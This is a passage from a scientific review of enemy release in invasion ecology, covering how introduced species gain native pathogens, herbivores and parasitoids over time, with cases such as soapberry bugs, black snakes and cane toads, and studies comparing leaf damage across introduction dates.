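An enemy that did not evolve with a plant has to be able to use it. Bufford and colleagues studied what makes this likely in *Taxonomic similarity, more than contact opportunity, explains novel plant–pathogen associations* (2016), using 150 years of New Zealand records of fungi and fungus-like pathogens. About a third of the plants and a third of the pathogens had at least one new partner, meaning a native plant with an alien pathogen or an alien plant with a native pathogen. Taxonomic similarity between the native and alien floras and the number of records, a proxy for collecting effort, best explained why some species had more new partners than others. Pathogen traits and the chance of contact explained less.

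Related plants tend to share defensive chemicals, so a pathogen that can infect one can often infect the other. Researchers tested this by putting pathogens from one plant onto another in 962 pairings. Disease followed in 67 per cent of pairings within a genus (of which there were only nine), 44 per cent within a family and 30 per cent between more distant plants. A close relationship therefore makes infection more likely, but is not necessary for it.

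The European data seem to contradict this, since relatedness to native plants had almost no effect there on the number of enemies. But few introduced plants in Europe lack native relatives, so there is little contrast to measure. Of the 3,535 introduced plants that Schulte and colleagues considered, 70 per cent had a native relative in the same genus, another 26 per cent had one in the same family, and 4 per cent had neither. The categories are also coarse at the scale of a continent, because a plant introduced to Spain counts as related to the native flora even if its only native relative grows in Finland. The database also omits plants with no recorded enemies, which hides some of the effect if unrelated plants are the most likely to have none recorded. Finally, the European totals include any old enemies that followed their hosts, and those don't need a native relative, although Schulte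 and colleagues expect them to be a small fraction.

Schertler and colleagues modelled new pairings of pathogens and plants across 201 regions of the world and found that contact mattered more than relatedness when both were measured on a common scale. The odds that a given pairing was new were about 3.5 times as high when the pathogen was one standard deviation more widespread outside its native range. They were about 13 per cent lower when the evolutionary distance between the pathogen's hosts and the local plants was one standard deviation greater. Widespread pathogens are also better recorded, which may inflate the 3.5 figure.

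Relatedness still clearly affected which hosts the pathogens gained. Of 438 pathogens whose host ranges the team could compare with and without the new pairings, 324 had stayed within the range of related plants they already infected. Most likely, relatedness limits which plants a pathogen can infect, while trade and spread determine which of those plants it reaches. Pathogens in different world regions differ greatly in which plants they have reached, so contact explains more at that scale. They differ less within one country, which makes the effect of relatedness easier to see.

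### Foreign oaks and native insects

Insects should follow the same rule if they take up new plants by ecological fitting, using traits they already have. An insect that eats a local oak should then also eat a foreign oak that resembles it. *Phylogenetic and trait similarity to a native species predict herbivory* (Pearse and Hipp, 2009) found this pattern among foreign oaks in a grove at the University of California, Davis. The grove holds 57 kinds of foreign oak and one abundant native, the valley oak, according to *Relatedness to a native and leaf traits predict herbivory on non-native oaks* (Pearse and Hipp, 2010). The same insects could reach all the trees, so opportunity alone could not explain why some suffered more damage than others. *After the introduction* (Pearse, 2011) reported that similarity to a local oak, measured by either leaf traits or ancestry, also predicted total insect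 damage across about 80 introduced oaks.

The pattern differed between kinds of insect, however. Among the 57 oaks, ancestry predicted which trees gall-making insects colonised and how many settled there. It did not predict the damage done by chewing, leaf-mining and sap-feeding insects, which tend to have broader diets. This is hard to reconcile with the result for total damage, but it fits the prediction of Blaustein and colleagues that generalists come first. Specialists on native trees can use a foreign tree only if it is a close relative. A gall insect, for example, makes the tree grow a chamber around its young, which requires a close match with the tree's chemistry. A caterpillar that already eats several families of tree only needs leaves that are not too tough or toxic.

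Pearse and Hipp (2014), in *Native oak diversity increases herbivory to non-native oaks*, surveyed collections of foreign oaks across the United States and found more leaf damage in regions with more native oak species. In those regions a foreign oak was, on average, more closely related to the native oaks around it. Foreign oaks still had some release from enemies. They lost less leaf than native oaks overall, according to the University of Illinois, and those in places without native oaks lost even less. Pearse and Hipp measured damage to leaves but did not determine whether it slows the trees' growth or spread.

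*Global Study of Plant‐Herbivore Interactions Reveals Similar Patterns of Herbivory* found no link between herbivore damage and local plant diversity, on sites with 4 to 37 plant species per 100 square metres. This seems to conflict with Pearse and Hipp's result, but the global study counted all plants, while Pearse and Hipp counted oaks. Both results can be true, because an insect that needs an oak can't use thirty species of grass and daisy. The enemies a foreign plant meets depend more on its relatives nearby than on the total number of local plant species.

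### Parasitoids on introduced insects

Introduced insects leave parasitoids behind, much as introduced plants leave insects behind, and native parasitoids in the new region then attack them. Entomologists have compared 87 sets of native parasitoids on introduced plant-eating insects with the parasitoids that attack the same insects at home. The sets in the new regions had fewer species, a larger share of generalists and generally lower attack rates. The number of parasitoid species showed a weak tendency to rise over the first 150 years, but the ratio of generalists to specialists did not change. Insects with many parasitoids at home also tended to attract many abroad, so some of their vulnerability seems to come from their own traits. Entomologists did not identify those traits, and neither the insect's taxonomic order nor how well it hides inside plant tissue had a strong influence.

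*Temporal and spatial variations in the parasitoid complex* compares two possible reasons why the horse chestnut leaf miner, a moth that has spread across Europe, gains parasitoids over time even though the native ones were there from the start. Under the geographic spread hypothesis, the moth gains parasitoids because it keeps moving into areas where new ones live. Under the adjustment hypothesis, local parasitoids need time to get used to the moth, and some need longer than others. If spread is the cause, the gains should stop once the moth has filled the continent. If adjustment is the cause, attacks should keep rising in places the moth reached long ago.

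Each hypothesis fitted one species of small parasitic wasp. Attacks by *Cirrospilus talitzkii* followed the pattern expected from geographic spread, while attacks by *Pediobius saulius* rose in a way that suggested changes in behaviour, seasonal timing or biology, some of which may be evolutionary. Across all the parasitoids, the share of leaf miners attacked rose the longer the moth had been in an area, and varied with geography and climate. It remained very low compared with the share in long-established pairings of host and parasitoid.

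None of the parasitoids appeared to be a specialist, although the researchers could not rule out that some of the species they identified were each several species with narrower host ranges. They suggest that specialists need more than a few decades to appear, particularly when the invader lives in a way that no native host does. Parasitoids already suited to a leaf miner's way of life could attack it if it had close native counterparts, just as insects from native oaks feed on a foreign oak. No such parasitoids were available to attack the horse chestnut leaf miner.

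Chance also plays a part in which parasitoids switch hosts. In *The colonization of native phytophagous insects in North America by exotic parasitoids*, Hawkins and Marino found that 16 per cent of 313 foreign parasitoid species released in North America against insect pests had moved onto native insects. The factors they examined largely failed to predict which ones, and they concluded that biological control workers have no rules of thumb for this. They blamed the quality of the records as well as the randomness of host shifts, so better data might still reveal a pattern.

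### Bank voles in Ireland

The bank vole shows how few enemies an introduced animal may pick up from the animals around it. People brought the vole to Ireland, probably from Germany, and it has spread from near Foynes in County Limerick at a little over 2 kilometres a year. The only other small rodent in Ireland's woods is the native wood mouse. In *Longitudinal study of a rodent invasion reveals shifts in host pathogen interactions*, McManus, Galan and colleagues (2026) trapped 498 voles and 584 mice between 2016 and 2022 and tested their spleens for DNA from microbes that might cause disease.

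They compared the animals trapped in 2021 with rodents from French forests. *Bartonella*, a group of bacteria that fleas transmit, infected 43 per cent of French voles, 0.5 per cent of Irish voles and 56 per cent of Irish wood mice. A second bacterium, *Mycoplasma haemomuris*, infected 40 per cent of French voles, 1 per cent of Irish voles and 46 per cent of Irish mice. So the Irish voles had mostly lost these infections and had hardly acquired them again, although about half of the mice in the same woods carried each one. The DNA method identifies *Bartonella* only as a group, so the mice may carry kinds that do not infect voles easily, in which case they were never a source of this enemy for the voles. The comparison also relies on French voles, although the Irish voles probably came from Germany.

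Ireland had few other enemies for an invader to pick up. Five groups of bacteria found in French rodents were absent from the Irish samples of both species. An invader can gain only the native enemies that live in its new range, and an island with few related animals may have few enemies that suit the invader.

The Sarcocystidae, a family of single-celled parasites that includes *Toxoplasma*, infected 37 per cent of the voles over the whole study but fewer than 2 per cent of the mice. The mice are therefore unlikely to be the main source, and the parasite may have come with the voles, though McManus and colleagues did not identify the species involved. The share of infected voles fell between 2016 and 2022, most clearly in the autumn samples, and in 2016 it was lower around Foynes, where voles had lived longest, than at the edge of their spread. Six years is a short period for a wild population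 whose infections vary with season and age, but this is one of the few cases in which researchers returned to the same places instead of relying on a chronosequence, and they did not find the steady gain one would predict.

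## How native enemies learn and evolve to attack a new host

Native enemies that can't use a newcomer straight away through ecological fitting have to learn how, which may take months, or evolve the ability, which takes generations. Native species have done both within a human lifetime, but in some cases they learned or evolved to avoid the invader.

### From first contact to adaptation

An insect has to find a new plant, accept it as food and survive on it before natural selection can improve its use of the plant. *Butterflies embrace maladaptation and raise fitness in colonizing novel host* (Singer and Parmesan, 2019) describes these steps in Edith's checkerspot, a butterfly of western North America. A female looks for plants by sight, lands on one and tastes it with her front legs. If the taste suits her, she picks a height on the plant, feels for a spot with her egg-laying organ and lays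 a clutch. The eggs take two weeks to hatch, and the caterpillars have to feed for two more weeks before they can go dormant for the summer, so a plant that withers within a month is a bad choice even if it tastes right. Of 57 populations, 43 used a single kind of plant, although many had other suitable kinds available.

An insect may accept a plant that its young can't survive on. *Preference, performance, and chemical defense in an endangered butterfly* describes butterflies that lay eggs on an introduced plant where few of their young survive, which ecologists call an ecological trap. Selection then favours females that refuse the plant, so the population should become less inclined to attack it. Selection favours greater use of a new host only if the enemy does at least as well on it from the start as on its old hosts.

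A native enemy doesn't have to be well adapted to a new host to do well on it, though. At Rabbit Meadow in California, the checkerspot butterflies laid mainly on lousewort, a long-lived plant, and avoided an annual called *Collinsia* that usually withered too soon. From about 1967, loggers cleared patches of forest, which killed the lousewort there because it is partly parasitic on conifers. The fires they set afterwards fertilised the soil, and *Collinsia* lived longer in the clearings. By 1979 the butterflies had begun to use it, and by the mid-1980s they had colonised all the larger clearings. Their numbers boomed even though six of their traits, including how many eggs they laid in a clutch, still suited the lousewort. Both plants are native, but a foreign plant that is easy to live on could gain an enemy in the same way.

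### Learning and inheritance

An animal can learn to use a new food or avoid a new danger within its own lifetime, and others may copy it. *Savviness of prey to introduced predators* (Wallach, Ramp and colleagues, 2022) collects examples from Australia. Burrowing bettongs, which are small marsupials, became warier within 18 months when researchers exposed a semi-captive group to cats. Brushtail possums with no experience of predators avoided cat urine a year after their release. Animals can also lose such wariness. Northern quolls that had spent 13 years on an island without cats or dingoes responded less to the scent of either than mainland quolls did.

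Predators can learn about new prey too. *Restoring vertebrate predator populations can provide landscape‐scale biological control*, a review of the pine marten's return in Europe, cites work by Carlsson and colleagues on native predators that learn to eat foreign prey. The marten eats grey squirrels, which did not evolve with it because people brought them from North America. The squirrels might learn to recognise the danger, but martens could still reach their nests in the trees and slow the population's growth. Fungi and viruses can't learn, so those that fail to infect a new plant can do so only after a genetic change.

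Researchers can raise the young of two populations in the same conditions to find out whether a difference between them is inherited. If the difference persists, the young's own experience did not cause it, but mothers can also affect their young without passing on different genes. *Dissecting the evolutionary impacts of plant invasions* (2007) reports that whether insect larvae survived on a plant depended mainly on the host their mother had experienced while her eggs matured. The mother's surroundings changed the size and composition of the eggs. Careful researchers therefore keep both populations in the same conditions for at least one full generation before measuring the offspring.

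### Soapberry bugs and the length of the beak

Most of the widely reported cases of native species evolving in response to invaders involve plant-eating insects that moved onto introduced plants, according to *Natives adapting to invasive species* (Carroll, 2007). Carroll's own examples are soapberry bugs. A bug drills through a seed's coat with its beak, injects digestive juices and sucks out the partly liquefied contents. If a pod surrounds the seed, the beak has to be long enough to reach through it.

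In Florida, the bugs' native host is a balloon vine with large inflated pods. In the 1950s, people widely planted a goldenrain tree from Taiwan on the peninsula, and the bugs moved onto it. Its fruits are flatter, and the bugs living on it have evolved shorter beaks in about 70 years, according to *Genetic Architecture of Contemporary Adaptation to Biotic Invasions*. The bugs on the two plants also differ in behaviour and physiology, because the seeds have different chemical defences and ripen at different times.

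In a reverse case in Australia, a native soapberry bug has colonised four balloon vines from tropical America. *Reticulate macro- and microevolution in an Australian soapberry bug* reports that three of the vines have much larger fruits than the bug's native hosts, and the bugs on those three have evolved longer beaks. The fourth vine doesn't inflate its fruit, and the bugs on it have shorter beaks. A general influence such as better food or a warmer climate would be unlikely to lengthen or shorten beaks according to the fruit.

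Entomologists raised both kinds of Florida bug in the same conditions, crossed them, and bred from individuals chosen for their beaks. All three methods showed that the differences in beak length are heritable. Field measurements alone can't show this, because a bug raised on a different seed might grow a different beak. Dated museum specimens can show whether beaks changed after the new plant spread or short-beaked bugs lived there all along, but they can't show inheritance, because the specimens can't be bred.

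Young soapberry bugs may limit a shift to a new host even when the adults' beaks fit its fruit, because the young die at much higher rates than adults. *Adult facilitation becomes competition as juvenile soapberry bugs age* explains that young bugs can't reach the seeds through the closed pods of Florida's native balloon vine and have to wait for the pods to open. Young bugs raised alone usually die before they visibly damage a seed, but in the field they feed among tens to thousands of others. A few colonists might therefore fail on a new plant where a large group would succeed.

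### Chinese tallow tree: adaptation or arrival

With soapberry bugs, researchers could compare one trait in one kind of insect on old and new hosts. The evidence from Chinese tallow tree, an Asian species that has invaded the southeastern United States, is harder to interpret. Siemann, Rogers and DeWalt (2006), in *Rapid adaptation of insect herbivores to an invasive plant*, used feeding tests and experimental gardens across areas where tallow had been introduced at different times. Insects did the most damage, and the trees performed worst, where tallow had been present longest. They concluded that release from insects helped the tree in the early years after its introduction, but that this benefit had since shrunk.

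The paper's title describes the change as adaptation, but its summary attributes it to an accumulation of insects. Either could produce the gradient. Suppose that in a newly invaded district five insect species each eat 2 per cent of the tallow leaves, so the trees lose 10 per cent, while in a district invaded a century earlier the trees lose 20 per cent. Ten species might now eat 2 per cent each, in which case no insect has changed. Or the same five species might eat 4 per cent each, perhaps because they have become better at using the tree. Even that would not prove they had evolved, since they might have learned to accept tallow, or might be more numerous where there is more of it.

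Measuring total damage in a garden can't separate these explanations. Researchers would have to collect the same insect species from old and new districts, raise their young on the same food, and offer them leaves from the same trees. If the insects from the old district ate more or grew faster, that would be good evidence of adaptation. The gradient also comes from comparing places where tallow arrived at different times, so differences in climate or soil could account for part of it. Whichever explanation is right, heavier damage to individual trees doesn't show that tallow has become less common.

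### Black snakes that stopped eating toads

The cane toad, which is very poisonous, reached Australia in 1935. Australia has no native toads, so local predators had never met its toxins. The red-bellied black snake feeds mainly on frogs and probably dies if it eats a large toad. Observers reported steep declines in the snakes after toads arrived.

Phillips and Shine (2006), in *An invasive species induces rapid adaptive change in a native predator*, collected 12 black snakes from places where toads had lived for 40 to 60 years and 12 from places without toads. They offered each snake a dead frog and a dead toad with its large poison glands removed. All 24 ate the frog. Six of the 12 snakes from places without toads ate the toad, and none of the snakes from places with toads did. Phillips and Shine also gave 41 snakes a small dose of toad toxin and measured how much it slowed their swimming.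 The toxin slowed snakes from places with toads less than it slowed the others, and the longer toads had been in a place, the more resistant its snakes were.

They then tested whether individual snakes could have developed these differences during their lives. They fed 16 snakes from toad-free places on mice and lizards, and laced one meal with toad toxin, at about two-thirds of the dose that would kill half of such snakes. The snakes went on eating that kind of prey as readily as before. In a second test, four smaller doses over about a month did not make snakes more resistant. In the final trial, the dosed snakes lost 42 per cent of their speed and the controls lost 24 per cent, though chance could explain that gap. Learning and acquired resistance both seemed unlikely, so Phillips and Shine concluded that the snakes had evolved, in fewer than 23 generations of about three years each.

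They inferred inheritance by ruling out alternatives and didn't breed the snakes, so their evidence is weaker than the crosses with soapberry bugs. They acknowledge that some feature of a real toad, missing from a poisoned mouse, might help a snake learn. The preference test also involved only 24 animals. The trend in resistance with years of exposure is harder to explain without evolution, because repeated doses did not produce resistance in the laboratory. A change in body shape also suggests evolution. Phillips and Shine (2004), in *Adapting to an invasive species*, found that black snakes in areas with toads had smaller heads for their body size. Head size limits the size of prey a snake can swallow, so a small-headed snake is less likely to swallow a toad big enough to kill it.

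These changes help the snake survive the toad but not control it. A snake that refuses to eat toads kills none, even if it can now tolerate the poison better. Adaptation by native species can therefore reduce the harm an invader does without reducing its numbers, and the snake population might recover even if there are just as many toads.

### How many generations prey need

When the invader is a predator, many native prey at first fail to recognise it, which ecologists call prey naiveté. In *Global determinants of prey naiveté to exotic predators*, Anton, Geraldi and colleagues (2020) combined the results of experiments from 40 studies around the world. They found that naiveté declined with the number of prey generations since the predator's introduction, and estimated that prey need about 200 generations on average before they defend themselves against it. Prey were most naive where no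 native predator belonged to the same genus as the introduced one.

Two hundred generations would take 100 years for an animal that breeds twice a year, 200 years for one that breeds annually and 600 years for a black snake, but black snakes stopped eating toads in fewer than 23 generations. The average is also a poor guide to land animals, because Anton and colleagues found overall naiveté in the sea and in fresh water but not on land.

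Wallach and colleagues disputed the figure with a narrower analysis. They took 26 studies, with 134 experiments on 36 species of small wild mammal, and compared how the animals reacted to the scent of native and introduced predators such as cats and foxes. Reactions differed from those to a control scent by an average of 0.6 standard deviations for both native and introduced predators, so they found no difference for experience to reduce. *Prey responses to foxes are not determined by nativeness* describes a similar result in the field. Small mammals in the deserts of Australia, where foxes arrived in the nineteenth century, became as vigilant at the scent of a fox as those in Israel and North America, where foxes are native.

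Wallach and colleagues also found no relationship between wariness and the number of generations since contact, but this is weaker evidence. They estimated a gain of 0.003 standard deviations per generation, with a plausible range from a loss of 0.008 to a gain of 0.014. Over 100 generations, the upper end would add 1.4 standard deviations, a very large effect. The data can't rule out slow improvement, though the equal averages suggest that most of these mammals had already caught up. The analysis covered only populations that still lived alongside the predator, and Wallach and colleagues accept that naiveté may have contributed to past extinctions.

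Recognising a new predator is also not enough to protect prey. *Multi-trophic native and non-native prey naïveté shape marine invasion success* distinguishes prey that fail to recognise a new predator from prey that recognise it but respond badly, respond well but are still outmatched, or hide so much that they go hungry. When golden eagles colonised islands off California, the island foxes soon became active at different hours, but their numbers kept falling.

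### What sets the pace of evolution

Plant and animal breeders predict how fast a trait will change with a simple equation:

R = h² × S

S is the difference between the average of the whole population and the average of the individuals that breed. The heritability, h², is the share of that difference that their offspring inherit, and R is the resulting change in one generation. Suppose an insect species has an average beak length of 8 millimetres, and a new fruit suits a beak of 6. If the insects that breed have beaks 0.1 millimetres shorter than average and the heritability is 0.5, the average beak shortens by 0.05 millimetres per generation and reaches 6 millimetres after 40 generations. That would take about 13 years for an insect with three generations a year, and 120 years for an animal with the generation time of a black snake.

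Insects arriving from the old host slow this down because they bring back genes for long beaks. If one bug in a hundred is a newcomer each generation, the same change takes about 51 generations. If one in twenty is a newcomer, the population never completes it. Once its beaks are 1 millimetre shorter than those on the old host, the newcomers lengthen the average by 0.05 millimetres a generation, which cancels the shortening from selection. This calculation assumes constant selection and heritability, but selection weakens as beaks approach the best length, so both figures are probably too low.

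By the same equation, severe losses need not produce adaptation. If an invader kills half of a native population at random, the survivors resemble the dead, S is zero and the population does not adapt. Phillips, Greenlees and colleagues make this point about death adders, another Australian snake harmed by toads, in *Predator behaviour and morphology mediates the impact of an invasive species*. They argue that the speed of adaptation depends on how closely the harm is tied to differences between individuals. In the keelback, an Australian snake that eats frogs and toads, Phillips (2004) found that resistance to toad toxin was highly heritable and had no apparent drawbacks, but that selection was weak. He still judged the species capable of a rapid response.

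Some populations lack the genetic variation they would need to adapt to a new host. Entomologists offered leaf beetles plants from the daisy family that were not their normal hosts. In about half of the combinations of beetle and plant, they found no evidence of genetic variation in how much the beetles ate, sometimes because hardly any ate at all. Genetic variation in whether the young survived was even rarer. Genetic variation was most common on plants closely related to the beetles' normal host, so relatedness seems to affect which plants an insect could evolve to use as well as which it can use now.

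Variation can also come from other populations. The longest beaks among the Australian soapberry bugs arose when two distantly related groups interbred. Each group lived on a different native plant and had shorter beaks. Interbreeding can speed up adaptation or hold it back, depending on which genes the newcomers bring.

A generalist with plenty of other food gains little from getting better at using one new plant, so selection for doing so should be weak. That would fit the lasting share of generalists among the enemies of introduced plants in Europe, although the European records don't test this explanation.

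### The invader evolves too

An introduced species also changes while its enemies are adapting. Phillips and Shine report that toads become smaller, and less toxic for their size, the longer they have lived in a place. This makes them less dangerous to snakes, independently of any evolution in the snakes. Shine (2011), in *Invasive species as drivers of evolutionary change*, adds that the process of invading can alter how fast a species spreads, partly through selection and partly through processes that don't benefit the species.

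When compensatory release happens over generations, as unused defences are lost, ecologists call it the evolution of increased competitive ability (EICA). Siemann, Rogers and DeWalt found that tallow trees grown from Asian seed survived less well than trees grown from American seed, which fits this idea. In a larger experiment, Siemann, DeWalt and colleagues (*An experimental test of the EICA hypothesis in multiple ranges*, 2016) planted 1,000 tallow trees from 14 populations in seven gardens and followed them for three growing seasons. Trees from the invaded regions outperformed those from the native range whether or not the team suppressed insects. American tallow seems to have become more vigorous, but its advantage doesn't seem to depend on how many insects attack it.

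If a plant's defences decline while it is free of enemies, a returning enemy may do unusually well at first. Wild parsnip grew in New Zealand for about 150 years without the parsnip webworm, a European caterpillar that eats its flowers. The webworm arrived in 2004. Ecologists collected seed from populations that had and had not been attacked, and planted it in gardens alongside American parsnips, which have lived with the webworm for over a century. They expected the New Zealand plants to evolve better defences quickly, making the webworm less effective over time. In such a case, a test made soon after an enemy arrives might overstate its long-term effect.

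### When adaptation becomes a trap

An enemy can also adapt so completely to an introduced host that it can't survive without it. Cattle ranchers brought English plantain, a European weed, to Schneider's Meadow in Nevada, where the butterfly Edith's checkerspot fed on *Collinsia*. A female that fed longer as a caterpillar could lay more eggs, but she laid them later, which left her young less time to finish feeding before the plants withered. Plantain lives much longer, so it removed this tradeoff. Singer and Parmesan (2018) found in *Lethal trap created by adaptive evolutionary response to an exotic resource* that caterpillars survived better on plantain than on *Collinsia* from the start, even though they developed more slowly.

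The butterflies evolved quickly. In 1982, 5 per cent preferred plantain, and by 2005 all did, according to *Mosaics of climatic stress across species' ranges*. Singer (2011), in *Butterflies fall off anthropogenic adaptive peak and meet their doom*, put the heritability of egg-laying preference at about 0.9, which is very high. The butterfly has one generation a year, so the change took 23 generations. If daughters had copied their mothers' preference, a rise from 5 to 99 per cent in that time would have required females that preferred plantain to leave about 40 per cent more surviving daughters each generation than the others. The population was also large and isolated, so few butterflies can have come in from places where *Collinsia* was still the main food.

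The cattle left in 2005, after the rancher died. Grass grew up around the plantain and cooled the caterpillars, which need warmth, and the butterflies died out. *Collinsia* grew in drier spots that the grass did not affect, and Singer and Parmesan think the population would have survived if some females had still laid eggs on it. The flush of grass soon passed, but nobody saw a checkerspot there between 2008 and 2012. Butterflies from elsewhere recolonised the meadow in 2013 and 2014, feeding only on *Collinsia*.

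Cosmos' *A rancher dies, and butterflies lose the farm* quotes the researchers' 1993 warning that "human cultural evolution can be even faster than the rapid genetic adaptation" of the insects, so a population adapted to one way of managing land could suffer when people changed it. The more strongly selection favoured feeding on plantain, the sooner the butterflies lost the alternative that would have saved them. Any harm they did to the plantain also ended when they died out.

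Taylor's checkerspot, an endangered butterfly of the Pacific Northwest, came to depend on the same weed more than a century ago. *Plant Pathogen Invasion Modifies the Eco-Evolutionary Host Plant Interactions* (Severns and Guzman-Martinez, 2021) describes how a fungal disease from Europe reached the butterfly's habitat in the mid-2000s and began killing plantain leaves in winter. The disease is active for about 60 days between January and March, when the caterpillars are feeding. Only one native plant, a species of *Collinsia*, can feed them then, and it is rare where the butterfly lives. The plantain had gained another enemy, and the butterfly lost much of its winter food as a result.

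## Whether damage rises as enemies accumulate

The number of enemy species on an introduced plant can grow for centuries, but enemy release fades only if the damage they do grows too. Ecologists have tested this by comparing damage on plants that arrived at different dates. Some studies find that release has mostly gone within 50 to 150 years, while others find it intact in plants that have been abroad for two centuries. Chinese tallow tree suffers the most damage where it has grown longest, which fits the first group, but it is only one species.

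### Release that fades with time

The best-known evidence is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many separate studies on a common scale. *Are invaders moving targets?* (Hawkes 2007) compared plants of the same species at home and abroad, and introduced plants with native species of the same genus. Plants were larger, reproduced more and lost less to herbivores in their new range than at home, though pathogen attack varied widely. Release from both herbivores and pathogens was greatest in recent arrivals and disappeared in older ones.

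Later papers give different figures for how long this took. *The great escape* (Xirocostas, Ollerton and colleagues, 2023) describes strong release in plants introduced less than 50 years ago, and damage similar to that in the native range for plants introduced 50 to 200 years ago. *Evolution of defense and herbivory in introduced plants* describes damage rising until about 150 years after introduction. *When the novelty wears off* puts the duration of release at "as little as 50 yr". All three describe the same analysis, so 50 years is best read as the period when release is clearest.

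Hawkes thought the curve reflected rapid evolution that later slowed, and that the early decades might be the best time to eradicate an invader. But release from enemies would fade along a similar curve if generalists arrived before specialists, as Blaustein and colleagues expected. The result also depends on what is compared. Introduced plants had as much herbivore damage as their native relatives, but less pathogen damage.

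Hawkes also grew native and introduced species of *Senecio*, the ragwort genus, side by side in Britain. Aphids and pathogens attacked the introduced species less than the native ones. This advantage varied more from year to year in species introduced over 300 years ago than in recent arrivals. If the advantage becomes erratic before it disappears, a one-summer survey of a species introduced long ago could easily detect it or miss it.

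*Evolution of defense and herbivory in introduced plants* criticises Hawkes's chronosequence for offering only snapshots of different species. It also describes a study that followed one species through time. Zangerl and Berenbaum used herbarium specimens of wild parsnip to show that its chemical defences declined after it reached a new range, then rose again once the parsnip webworm arrived. A test of enemy release could therefore have given opposite results depending on the decade. Yet in a survey of 199 studies of invaders' effects, 40 per cent took no account of the time since introduction.

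### Soil feedback

Much of the harm to a plant happens at its roots, where nobody can see it. Researchers measure it through soil feedback, the effect that a plant's growth has on the soil and that the soil then has on later plants. They take soil in which the species has already grown, so that the organisms living on its roots have had time to build up. They plant new seedlings of the species in this soil and others in a comparison soil, often the same soil after sterilising, and weigh them some weeks or months later. One common measure is

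feedback = ln(weight in the species' own soil ÷ weight in the comparison soil)

If seedlings reach 8 grams in their own soil and 10 grams in sterile soil, the feedback is ln(8/10), or −0.22. A negative value means the organisms in the soil do more harm than good, and zero means harm and benefit cancel out. The feedback includes the effects of root fungi that supply nutrients as well as those of nematodes and root rots, so it can become more negative because a plant has gained enemies or because it has lost partners.

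*Negative soil feedbacks accumulate over time for non-native plant species* (Diez, Dickie and colleagues, 2010) found more negative feedback in plants that established in New Zealand longer ago. The feedback was also more negative for widespread species but weaker for locally abundant ones. Diez and colleagues infer that plants gather harmful soil organisms as they spread, and that these organisms may limit how common a plant becomes in one place. The link with abundance fits that idea, but it could also arise if the plants that suffer least from their own soil are the ones that become abundant. Pot experiments can't settle this because they don't follow populations.

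Two members of that team, Philip Hulme and Richard Duncan, also worked on a test that went against the earlier result. In *The influence of residence time and geographic extent*, McGinn, Putten and colleagues (2018) studied 11 European clovers that now grow wild in New Zealand. They grew each one in soil from New Zealand and in soil from Spain and the United Kingdom. Clovers depend on root bacteria called rhizobia for nitrogen, so the team used a statistical method to separate the effect of these bacteria from that of harmful organisms.

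On average, the New Zealand soils inhibited the clovers less than the European soils did, which implies some release from soil enemies. A few species accounted for this difference, and most were inhibited about equally by both sets of soils. The strength of release was not significantly related to how long a clover had been in New Zealand or how far it had spread there, and McGinn and colleagues doubt that release from soil enemies generally fades over time.

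The two results conflict less than they appear to, because they come from different comparisons. A clover that grows 20 per cent less in its own soil in New Zealand has a strong negative feedback, but if it also grows 20 per cent less in its own soil in Spain, it shows no release from its enemies. Diez and colleagues found that older arrivals suffer more from the soil in New Zealand, but unlike McGinn and colleagues, they did not compare this with the effect of soil on the same plants at home. Eleven similar species are also a small sample for detecting an effect of time.

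### Michigan gardens and the link with invasiveness

Introduced plants that arrived earlier could suffer more damage because they grow in different places from recent arrivals. Schultheis, Berardi and Lau (2015), in *No release for the wicked*, ruled that out by planting 61 species in common gardens in Michigan. Over three years, they recorded damage by insects and browsing mammals on native plants, introduced plants that had become invasive and introduced plants that had not. Introduced plants that had been in the region longer suffered more damage. So did those that had spread further, whether the team measured spread by counties in Michigan, across five Midwestern states or across the United States.

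The invasive species suffered the most insect damage of the three groups, but they should have suffered the least if release from enemies made plants invasive. Schultheis and colleagues concluded that release does not generally explain invasiveness in that region.

In *The Role of Biotic Interactions in Biological Invasions*, the dissertation that contains this work, Schultheis (2015) found that insect damage rose with years in Michigan only among introduced plants that had not become invasive. Enemy release in this garden therefore faded mainly in plants that nobody needed to control. The invasive plants may already have had most of the insects that could feed on them, since they were common enough for insects to find.

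In a second experiment, Schultheis fenced out mammals and sprayed insecticide on some plots to see how much damage harmed the plants. Enemies harmed the invasive species about as much as the others, and the invasive species were no better at tolerating damage. The dissertation reports that both the damage to introduced plants and the resulting harm increased with residence time and spread. This is stronger evidence than leaf loss alone, because a plant may easily replace a lost leaf.

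Invasive plants had the least insect damage in a study on the Pacific island of Moʻorea. For *Invasive plants reduce functional feeding diversity and trophic interactions of insect herbivores* (2026), Supple and Lee collected 3,000 freshly fallen leaves from 12 woody species and measured the area that insects had damaged. Insects had damaged 13.4 per cent of the leaf area of native species, 8.7 per cent for introduced species that had not become invasive, and 3.9 per cent for invasive species. Supple and Lee suggest that insects may have kept the non-invasive introduced species from spreading.

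Time since introduction could also explain these numbers. Three of the four non-invasive introduced species came with Polynesian settlers, who reached the island around 900 to 1000 AD. Two of the four invaders, the African tulip tree and miconia, arrived in the 1930s. If the groups differ only in how long ago they arrived, damage on introduced plants rose slowly, from 29 per cent of the native level to 65 per cent over most of a thousand years. But each group has only four species, and the Polynesian introductions include a hibiscus with a close relative native to the island. Insects from the native tree could have moved onto it within a few years.

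### Surveys that found no effect of time

Xirocostas and colleagues report that Carpenter and Cappuccino tested 35 introduced species in 2005 and found no relationship between residence time and leaf damage. Xirocostas and colleagues then studied 16 European herbs that now grow wild in Australia. One trained observer estimated the damage on 11,600 leaves at five European and seven Australian sites during the 2019 growing seasons. The plants suffered 6.55 times as much leaf damage in Europe as in Australia, with a plausible range of about 3 to 14 times. All 16 species tended to have more damage in Europe, and the difference was statistically significant for eight.

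The team then tested whether the size of this difference was related to how long ago each species was first recorded in Australia. They found no significant relationship (P = 0.13; chance alone would produce a trend at least this strong about 13% of the time). Nor was its size significantly related to range size, temperature, rainfall, humidity or altitude.

The 16 species had been in Australia for roughly 120 to 220 years, so none was in the early period when Hawkes found release most clearly, and the survey could not have detected a fall in release during the first 50 years. But it does conflict with the later part of Hawkes's curve. If damage returns to its home level within 150 or 200 years, most of these plants should have had about as much damage as in Europe, and they had far less.

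The largest survey, *Global Study of Plant‐Herbivore Interactions Reveals Similar Patterns of Herbivory*, covered 788 populations of 504 plant species, including 172 populations outside their native range. Researchers from 34 countries used one protocol. In most cases, they chose 30 plants at random, added the nearest neighbour of each and estimated the share of each plant that animals had eaten. Native and invasive plants had each lost about 5 per cent, and other introduced plants about 6 per cent. Ten species that the team surveyed in both their native and introduced ranges also showed no overall difference between the two.

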